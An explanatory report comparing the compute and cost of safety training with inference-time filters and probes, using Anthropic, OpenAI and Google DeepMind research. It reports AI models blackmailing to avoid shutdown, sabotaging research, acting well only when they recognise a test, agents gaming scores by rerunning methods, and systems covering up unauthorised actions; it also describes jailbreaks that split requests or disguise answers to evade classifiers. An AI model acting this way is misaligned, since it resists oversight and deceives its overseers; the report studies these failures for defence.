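# Training-time and inference-time spending on AI safety, and what the choice means for compute-based regulation

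## What is safety spending, and when in a model's life does it happen?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The predictions depend on numbers called parameters, or weights. Training compute is the computation that sets the weights, and inference compute is the computation that the trained model uses each time it runs. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

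Safety spending is the money a company spends to keep an AI model from doing harm, such as giving a user instructions for a weapon. Some of the money goes to staff and outside experts. Much of the rest buys computation, either for training or for inference. Safety training is any change to the weights or the training data that aims to make the model behave more safely. An inference-time safeguard, such as a filter on incoming prompts, acts while the model runs.

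### From raw text to daily use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, from gathering data to monitoring the finished product. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

Safety work can start before training. A model's developer, the organisation that trains it, gathers a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and can remove passages that teach dangerous skills. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights it published in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company removed harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had already built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Filtering trillions of tokens is expensive and error-prone,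 and it can lower the quality of the data. It is also often unclear what to remove, since the same virology paper may help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model predicts each successive piece of text in the data and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. For leading models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text.

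Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on much less, more carefully chosen material. Most safety training other than data filtering happens at this stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the training software shifts the weights towards the answers they prefer. In adversarial training, developers construct jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and train the model to refuse them. Unlearning methods try to suppress particular knowledge the model has already learned. Fine-tuning takes a moderate amount of computation and a great deal of human labour, so counting only FLOP understates its cost.

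Testing usually alternates with fine-tuning until the developer is satisfied. In one elaborate test, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b for biological and cyber misuse to learn how far an attacker with the published weights might get. It did not release those copies, and its internal safety group concluded that even they fell short of the company's threshold for high capability. A test does not change the model, but its result may lead the developer to spend on safety elsewhere. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that before launching a tool that lets its Claude models operate a computer, the company found that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, so it built new detection methods to run alongside it.

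After release, a model normally runs inside a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Inference-time safeguards are part of the system. The most common is a filter built on a safety classifier, a model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each for one type of harm. When a classifier flags a conversation, the software can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Other monitors check the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer, or its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Anthropic also does slower monitoring, in which it summarizes individual conversations and examines the summaries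 together, because an influence operation may look harmless one message at a time.

A company can also use more compute to run the main model on each prompt. In repeated sampling, the model writes several answers and a selection rule keeps one of them. In longer reasoning, the model writes a longer chain of thought before answering; the gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, describes both as ways to get more capability from a model, at a cost sometimes comparable to that of a small training run. Both can also serve safety, for instance if the selection rule keeps the answer that a classifier rates as least harmful.

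### What a token costs

Two approximations make it possible to compare these measures in one unit:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

Both formulas go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a model processes a token, in what is called the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which gives the 2. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so it adds 4, for a total of 6. The European Commission (2025) gives the same training formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models.

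This report uses one hypothetical model to compare compute use, legal thresholds and open release in the same numbers. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, round figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 9×10^24 FLOP. Each token the model processes after training, whether in the prompt or the answer, takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so an exchange of 1,000 tokens takes 2×10^14 FLOP.

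The training run would take about five million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, under the Commission's working assumption that training uses half of a chip's peak speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, assumed that renting an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. At that price, the run would cost about $9 million. This excludes staff, failed experiments and all other expenses beyond the final run. The example model is also modest compared with the leading models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

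One weakness of the formulas is that using a model's total parameter count overstates the compute for many current models. The example model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token, but many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters on any one token. For these, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts only the active parameters into the training formula. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters but only 5.1 billion active ones, so serving a token takes about 10^10 FLOP, a twentieth of the figure for the example model, which is close to it in size.

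The approximation is also less accurate for long conversations. Kaplan and colleagues left out a term that grows with the amount of text the model must take into account, because it was small for the models they studied. Suppose the example model has 80 layers and an internal width of 10,240, one of the shapes that yields 100 billion parameters. With 4,000 tokens of context, the missing term adds about 3 per cent to the compute needed per token. At about 123,000 tokens, it doubles the compute. The approximation is good enough for short chats, but it can be much too low for an agent that works through a long set of files.

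### A single bill and a running one

The developer pays for training once, and any safety it achieves is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes it at no extra cost. An inference-time safeguard adds a cost to every request, and whoever runs the model has to supply it because it isn't part of the weights.

Dividing one formula by the other shows that serving a dense model of any size has taken as much computation as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the example model, that is 45 trillion tokens, which a service handling 100 million 1,000-token exchanges a day would reach in 450 days.

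Now suppose that the developer of this service is considering two safety measures, with figures invented for illustration. One is a round of safety fine-tuning on a billion tokens, which takes 6×10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the original training run. The other is a filter with an overhead of 1 per cent, where overhead means the extra inference compute a safeguard needs, as a percentage of the compute needed to serve the model without it. At this volume of traffic, the filter uses 6×10^20 FLOP in three days, and it keeps running for as long as the service does. At a hundredth of the traffic, it would take most of a year to use as much compute as the fine-tuning. Which measure uses less compute therefore depends on how much people use the model, which the developer can only guess at before release. Repeated sampling takes far more compute than either. If the model wrote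 eight answers to every prompt at the original volume, and answers made up nearly all of the traffic, the extra compute would exceed that of the whole training run after about nine weeks.

Who pays also matters. An airline might offer its customers a chatbot built on the example model. The developer is the company that trained the model. The airline is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a product or service. The host is the organisation whose computers run the model, and it may be the developer, the airline or a third party such as a cloud company.

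In a hosted release, the weights stay on the host's computers and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. A developer that is also the host can pass every request through its own filters, improve those filters quickly, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. OpenAI warned that some users of its gpt-oss models would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products, and that it could not revoke access once it had released the weights.

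Some spending does not fall neatly on either side. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, separates inference during deployment from inference inside the training process, and a good deal of current training contains the latter. One case is synthetic data, text that a model writes so that developers can train on it. Suppose the example model writes 100 samples of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Writing all 100 takes more than three times as much computation as training on the ten. The money goes on inference, yet the result ends up in the weights. (The Commission uses the same ratio of samples as an illustration, and counts the computation behind all 100 as training compute if the data are not public.)

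Reinforcement learning also mixes training and inference, because the model has to write out attempts before the software can score them and adjust the weights. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training. That share may be rising. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small language models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on worked reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward only when every move was right. For a model with 20 million parameters, the share of the budget for reinforcement learning that gave the best play rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. Chess models of that size are weak evidence about commercial ones, but the trend fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which finds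 that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use.

A filter can use both training and inference compute. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves Claude models, some steered by a written prompt and some fine-tuned. Fine-tuning a classifier uses training compute once, but it doesn't change the main model's weights, and someone still has to run the classifier on every request. If the main model is transferred to someone else, they get the classifier only if its owner transfers that too. The type of compute a safety measure uses is therefore an imperfect guide to whether the protection is in the main model's weights.

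### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply or are presumed to apply. The United States set one at 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, and the European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the example model's 9×10^24. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that regulators chose compute mainly because it let them easily identify potentially dangerous models early. Heim and Koessler gave the fullest defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more damage. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, from the planned parameters and tokens, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the data or the code. Because compute also tracks cost,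 a threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler did not think that compute measured danger well, because it predicts a model's error rate in training, which predicts capability, which in turn predicts risk, and each of these predictions is imperfect. They wanted the threshold to be an initial filter, followed by closer tests of the models above it to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

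## What does safety training cost, and how well does it hold?

Safety training changes how likely a model is to give each possible answer. A base model can follow a request for a poison recipe with the recipe, a refusal or a second request, depending on what text seems likely to come next. The simplest method of safety training is supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write example conversations in which the assistant behaves as the developer wants. Training then adjusts the weights, as in pre-training, to make the tokens in the assistant's answers more probable. The developer hopes that the model will also refuse harmful requests that weren't in the examples, but the examples alone don't show how far this behavior will extend.

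In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices by scoring each answer. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so a lead of 2 points means an 88 per cent chance. The main model then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and the training software makes the main model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. With AI feedback, a model compares the answers instead, using written principles. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out such principles at length and plays a large part in training the company's Claude models, though the company warns in it that the models may not always behave as it describes.

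In a newer method, the developer has a model write articles, stories and podcast transcripts about how an AI should act and why. The developer then trains the base model on these documents in the same format as pre-training, before teaching it to chat. The reasoning is that a model learns what to expect of AI from text, including plenty of science fiction in which the AI turns on people.

### Where the money goes

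The final training run is usually cheap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its models not to resort to blackmail and sabotage in fictional test scenarios. The smallest successful dataset had 3 million tokens, and the largest had about 350 million. Training the example model would take 1.8×10^18 FLOP on the smallest dataset and 2.1×10^20 FLOP on the largest. At the rental price used to estimate $9 million for the whole original run, that would cost about $2 and $210, respectively. Reinforcement learning costs more because it involves inference.

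Safety's share of all training compute is harder to estimate. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning took about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, but that figure covers training for usefulness as well as safety, so safety's part was presumably smaller. Kutasov and colleagues give the sizes of separate datasets but no total for a released model. Even a developer might struggle to calculate the share, since one reinforcement learning run can reward a model both for following instructions and for declining harmful ones.

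Human labour costs far more than these small training runs. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2-Chat models. If we assume that each comparison cost a dollar and contained 1,000 tokens, the labour would cost $1.4 million, while training a preference model the size of the example model on them would cost about $840.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, give prices for the research itself. They paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours, or at most $1,200 each, to propose ways to train away faults such as flattery, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each training run took about half an hour on a single H200 chip, which rents for a few dollars an hour. The models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, but a run scaled up to the example model would still take just 7 to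 25 chip-hours.

The labour may be getting cheaper. Chen and colleagues set the same task for agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, which cost about $4 an hour in model use. On all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing results, and because their best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. In another project, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of automated alignment research, or $22 an hour including training. Automated researchers also need supervision. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by agents that reran an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

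Developers may also need less data than they have been using. The published recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, uses roughly 300,000 preference pairs. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 assembled about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of ten faults, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 chose its examples by their effect on that same audit, so the 65 per cent may partly reflect training for the test. Anthropic's work on blackmail is mainly about how much a developer should worry about that.

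### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

In fictional scenarios where Claude 4, released in 2025, worked as an agent with a goal and access to a company's email, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this behaviour came from a gap in the safety training, rather than from some part of training that had rewarded it. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats, with no examples of the model using tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

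The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime. The last column of the table gives the cost of the same training on the example model, because Anthropic does not publish Sonnet 4's size.

| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour | Compute cost on the example model |
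|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% | $0 |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% | $18 |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% | $17 |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% | $51 |
| Advice to a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% | $2 |

The first dataset had about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant always turned down a temptation very similar to those in the tests. Training on it helped surprisingly little. Results improved a great deal when the assistant also discussed its values. To get these responses, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, then deleted them before training. The advice data, in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only talks it through without using tools, matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the tokens.

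Training on the advice data also produced the best results on a broader automated audit, while training on near-copies of the tests did not improve the audit results. The quality of the answers mattered more than any other part of the training method. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

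Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay about research on the inner workings of models, reports that Sonnet 4.5 had also become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one, which is another reason to distrust the low score. When Anthropic researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, its rate of misbehaviour on the company's alignment tests rose from 0 to roughly 8 per cent. Training on near-copies of a test is therefore not only inefficient but also leaves the developer unable to rely on the test to find the fault.

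Training on documents that resembled the tests even less also worked. A mix of texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the rate was still falling when the researchers reached 350 million tokens of text. The benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents change what a model learns from later training. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents describing different values.

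OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported much less encouraging results. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens of fiction, mock news and other texts about AIs that choose the right action, one on the same amount of text about AIs that choose the wrong action, and one on neither. All three then went through the same training in reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version trained on well-behaved AIs scored best and the one trained on badly behaved AIs scored worst, as expected. On more realistic chat tests, those two versions scored about the same, and somewhat better than the version trained on neither set of texts. On tests of the model as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. In some tests the version trained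 on texts about badly behaved AIs did best, and the researchers had no good explanation for this.

Part of the disagreement may come from the training that followed the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, and its reinforcement learning covered mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. Anthropic checked whether the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning that itself rewarded harmless behaviour, which is an easier test. The findings also overlap on blackmail, one of only two chat tests on which OpenAI's first two versions clearly differed. The aligned documents helped on that test, which is also the one behind Anthropic's main figures for documents. A plausible reading is that documents make later safety training work better but can't replace it.

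Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic has applied its newer methods to every model released since Opus 4.5, so at least some of these incidents probably happened despite those methods.

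The blackmail experiments are compatible with Lindsey's judgement. The most obvious dataset generalised poorly, and the researchers found the better ones only after trying many variants. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other training rewarded cheating.

Using more varied training exercises or tests seems to help. When Anthropic added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to its reinforcement learning exercises, behaviour in the blackmail-type scenarios improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. Chen and colleagues had their agents optimise three to five tests for each fault, and the top-scoring method then improved results on an unseen test for all ten faults. Optimising a single test did not produce a method that generalised.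 Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training during which OpenAI's effect faded.

### What the model loses

Safety training can make a model worse at other things. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The change in reasoning performance is Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀), where J(θ₀) is the model's performance before safety training and J(θ) is its performance afterwards. There is a tax if Δ is negative.

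The concern that safety training weakens a model's other abilities is older than reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits the first thorough study to Lin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The losses in reasoning models can be large. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined models that had become less safe while learning to reason and were then given safety training. Training on DirectRefusal, a dataset that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without reasoning about them, lowered accuracy by 15.16 points in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.64 in another called LIMO. Training on SafeChain, a dataset whose examples include reasoning, reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less.

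These figures are better evidence about DirectRefusal than about safety training in general, because a model that learns from thousands of examples to stop thinking and refuse may well carry the habit into mathematics. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that safety training harms reasoning because most safety datasets contain reasoning written by people or another model, which pulls the target model away from its own way of reasoning. Rewriting the examples to resemble the target model's own output made average reasoning accuracy 30.2 per cent higher than ordinary fine-tuning did on DirectRefusal, and 21.2 per cent higher on another dataset, R1-ACT. Safety held up in both cases. Reasoning suffered more the further the data was from the model's own style. However, these percentages compare two kinds of safety training, so they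 don't show that the loss relative to the original model has been eliminated. The 2025 survey reports that earlier remedies still left a slight loss.

Small losses in capability are easy to miss. Anthropic's summary of the work by Chen and colleagues says that Claude found fixes for all ten faults "without degrading capabilities". In the full results, scores on a test of general knowledge held steady or rose for eight of the ten fixes, but scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, because the test had only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect a loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But if the fixes had no effect on this skill, all ten scores would fall by chance only about one time in a thousand. The true odds are somewhat higher, because the ten results share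 the same prompts and some share a model. The evidence points to a real loss in these small models, and Chen and colleagues say that their check rules out a collapse rather than showing that nothing changed.

Safety training may also cause false refusals, in which the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, so a safety score means little without a count of refusals on harmless ones. In the experiment with Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any training data that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The data that brought the model to 65 per cent passed this check, which suggests that safety can improve a lot without more false refusals.

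A developer pays for safety training once, but any ability the model loses affects users for as long as they use it. If the example model answers 100 million requests a day and safety training lowers its accuracy by one percentage point, users get a million more wrong answers every day. Like a filter's overhead, these errors increase with use, but they don't appear on anyone's computing bill.

### Correcting a mistake

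Safety training changes the weights, so correcting it means changing them again. The developer has to find the cause, prepare new data, retrain the model, repeat the tests and release a new version. Repeating the tests matters because fixing one fault can worsen another, as Chen and colleagues point out. Anthropic found the blackmail problem through checks it ran while training Claude 4, but didn't correct it thoroughly until Opus 4.5.

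Developers discover other faults only after release. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, which became apparent only from users' reports, according to *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a blog post by Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models. A developer that hosts its own model can restore the previous version within hours, but it then loses any improvements from the update.

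Automation is shortening part of this process. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes away faults such as flattery and political bias with very little human work. Sonnet 5 needed about 60 hours to try more than 50 sets of training data on the early version of Opus 4.8. Developers still need to retest the whole model before release, and companies that have built products on the old version may want to run their own tests.

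A filter is quicker to correct because it is separate from the model. When people discover a new jailbreak, the developer can retrain a small classifier or rewrite its instructions, check that it doesn't block too many harmless requests, and deploy it the same day without changing the main model's weights or abilities. But the model itself is still vulnerable to the jailbreak wherever someone runs it without the filter.

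## What do filters and monitors on a running model cost, and what do they stop?

Anthropic has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each classifier learns from a constitution, which here means a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, not the document of the same name that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone make a nerve agent.

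*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of these classifiers. A model with no training in harmlessness wrote both harmful and harmless requests and answers. The researchers had these translated, paraphrased and rewritten as known kinds of jailbreak, then fine-tuned Claude models on the results to make two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after each token it estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software cuts the answer off. Users can therefore read an answer as it is written, without waiting for a check on the finished text.

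### Two versions of the first system

The paper's best-known figures come from two different versions of this system. The first was a prototype whose classifiers were built from the same model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours between them on the attempt. Nobody got the system to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

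The second version used smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku models and a much longer list of permitted subjects, and its overhead was 23.7 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's later summary of the work, reports that jailbreaks succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time on an automated test about chemical weapons, compared with 86 per cent when the model had only its safety training. The outsiders did not attack this version in their thousands of hours of testing, so those hours and the 23.7 per cent overhead belong to different versions. According to the same summary, a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

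The 23.7 per cent is a ratio of prices, which follow compute only roughly. In a sample of real traffic, the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. One small model classifies the input and another classifies the output, so together they read each exchange once. Sharma and colleagues multiplied the token counts by Anthropic's public price for each model, then divided the classifiers' cost by the main model's. If the ratio held for compute, guarding the example model would take 4.7×10^10 FLOP per token, as much as having a second model with 24 billion parameters read every exchange.

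The paper also compares safety training with filters directly. The researchers took a random sample of the prompts that outsiders had used against the prototype and tested them on several set-ups. The attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time on a model without safety training and 14 per cent on one with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5 per cent. The filters clearly accounted for most of the reduction, though the attackers had often reworded their questions to look innocent, which probably explains why even the model without safety training gave so few harmful answers. The researchers had also tried fine-tuning the main model on successful attacks, but the training did not reliably generalise, for example from text to code. Anthropic had the same problem in its work on blackmail when it trained on near-copies of a test.

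A filter that lets some answers through may still be worth having, and Sharma and colleagues use a calculation to show why. They suppose that making a weapon takes 50 steps, and that a novice has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step with full instructions and a 50 per cent chance with half the detail. Based on the most successful attacker, they assume that someone facing the filter gets full instructions 60 per cent of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from 0.95^50, about 8 per cent, to 0.77^50, about two in a million. The size of this drop shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation treats every failure as final. The researchers acknowledge that a novice who notices a mistake and asks again would do much better.

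### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the costly classifier

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first-generation classifiers. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put back together, and others had the model disguise its answer. Both work because each classifier checks only one side of the conversation. These attacks have a drawback for the attacker, because they can make the model much less capable. Some lowered Claude's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74 per cent to as low as 32 per cent.

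*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, replaces the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This exchange classifier halved the rate of serious successful attacks but used 50 per cent more compute than the old pair. To save compute, the final design uses an activation probe to screen all traffic and pass about 5.5 per cent of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's and the classifier's scores before deciding whether to refuse. The probe can have a high false-alarm rate because an alarm only sends the exchange on for this second check.

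| Design | Compute (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving that Anthropic reports is the drop from 150 to 3.5, which compares the final design with the most compute-intensive of the four. Compared with the first generation, the saving is about 29-fold. None of the compute figures in the table is a share of the compute needed to serve Claude. Anthropic's summary puts that share at roughly 1 per cent "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", but the researchers tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model. The same filter adds a smaller percentage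 to a larger model's compute, so part of the fall from 23.7 to 1 per cent could come from the change of model. Most of the fall looks real, though, because 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent is 0.8 per cent, close to Anthropic's figure.

The reduction in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. However, when the researchers rebuilt the first-generation design for the comparison in the table, it refused only 0.073 per cent of production queries. Measured from that rate, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

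Outsiders spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts attacking the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight test questions, and it took 30 hours to find. No attack got all eight answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. That is a strong result, but the system's rate of serious vulnerabilities, the lowest in the table, rests on a single discovery. A second would have raised it to 0.0101 per thousand attempts, above the rates for both intermediate designs. The evidence that the new system needs far less compute is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is safer than the intermediate designs.

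### Reusing the model's own computation

A probe takes so little compute because it reuses the activations that the main model already produces for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and sums the results into a harmfulness score. With L layers and d activations per layer, this takes about 2 × L × d FLOP per token. For the example model, with 80 layers and a width of 10,240, that is 1.6 million FLOP, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the 2×10^11 FLOP needed to process the token.

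A single token can set off a high score by accident, so Anthropic's probe averages its scores over recent tokens. The training exchanges are labelled harmful or harmless only as a whole, although a harmful exchange may begin innocently. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored highest. This avoids penalising the probe for giving an innocent opening a low score, but penalises confident false alarms heavily. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe did almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers.

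Anthropic had tested the basic idea a year earlier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained monitors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. Their best linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2 per cent as much compute as the main model. A copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used 25 per cent as much. The researchers estimated that the probe would add 0.1 per cent to the main model's compute and the retrained layer 4.25 per cent, but these figures are only illustrative because the model's real dimensions are secret.

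They also give a formula for the cost of a two-stage system:

total cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

Suppose the probe adds the illustrative 0.1 per cent to all traffic, and the classifier adds 25 per cent to the traffic it checks. If the probe passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic, as in the later system, the total overhead is 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the classifier, so halving the probe's false alarms would nearly halve the total, while a lighter probe would save almost nothing.

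No one had tried to beat these early probes, and Google DeepMind's results suggest that this matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. It first shows that probes trained on short prompts can fail badly on long ones. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of the attacks buried in long stretches of code, because a few harmful lines barely change the average of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The researchers' preferred probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, missed 3 per cent.

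The probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system that consulted Flash only when the probe was unsure made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide. Google has since put probes into production. But when the researchers had a model rewrite the attacks as innocent-looking stories, the preferred probe missed 42 per cent and Flash missed 21 per cent.

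Anthropic says that probes are harder to fool than filters that read text, which is difficult to reconcile with that result. The subject may explain much of the difference. A request to find a weakness in software can come from an attacker or from the person paid to fix it, whereas few people have an ordinary reason to ask how to make a nerve agent. The companies also set up their probes differently. Google's checked only prompts, while Anthropic's also check answers, where harm is harder to hide. Google also set its threshold by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. A developer therefore can't infer much from Anthropic's success with weapons about how well the same method would protect against hacking.

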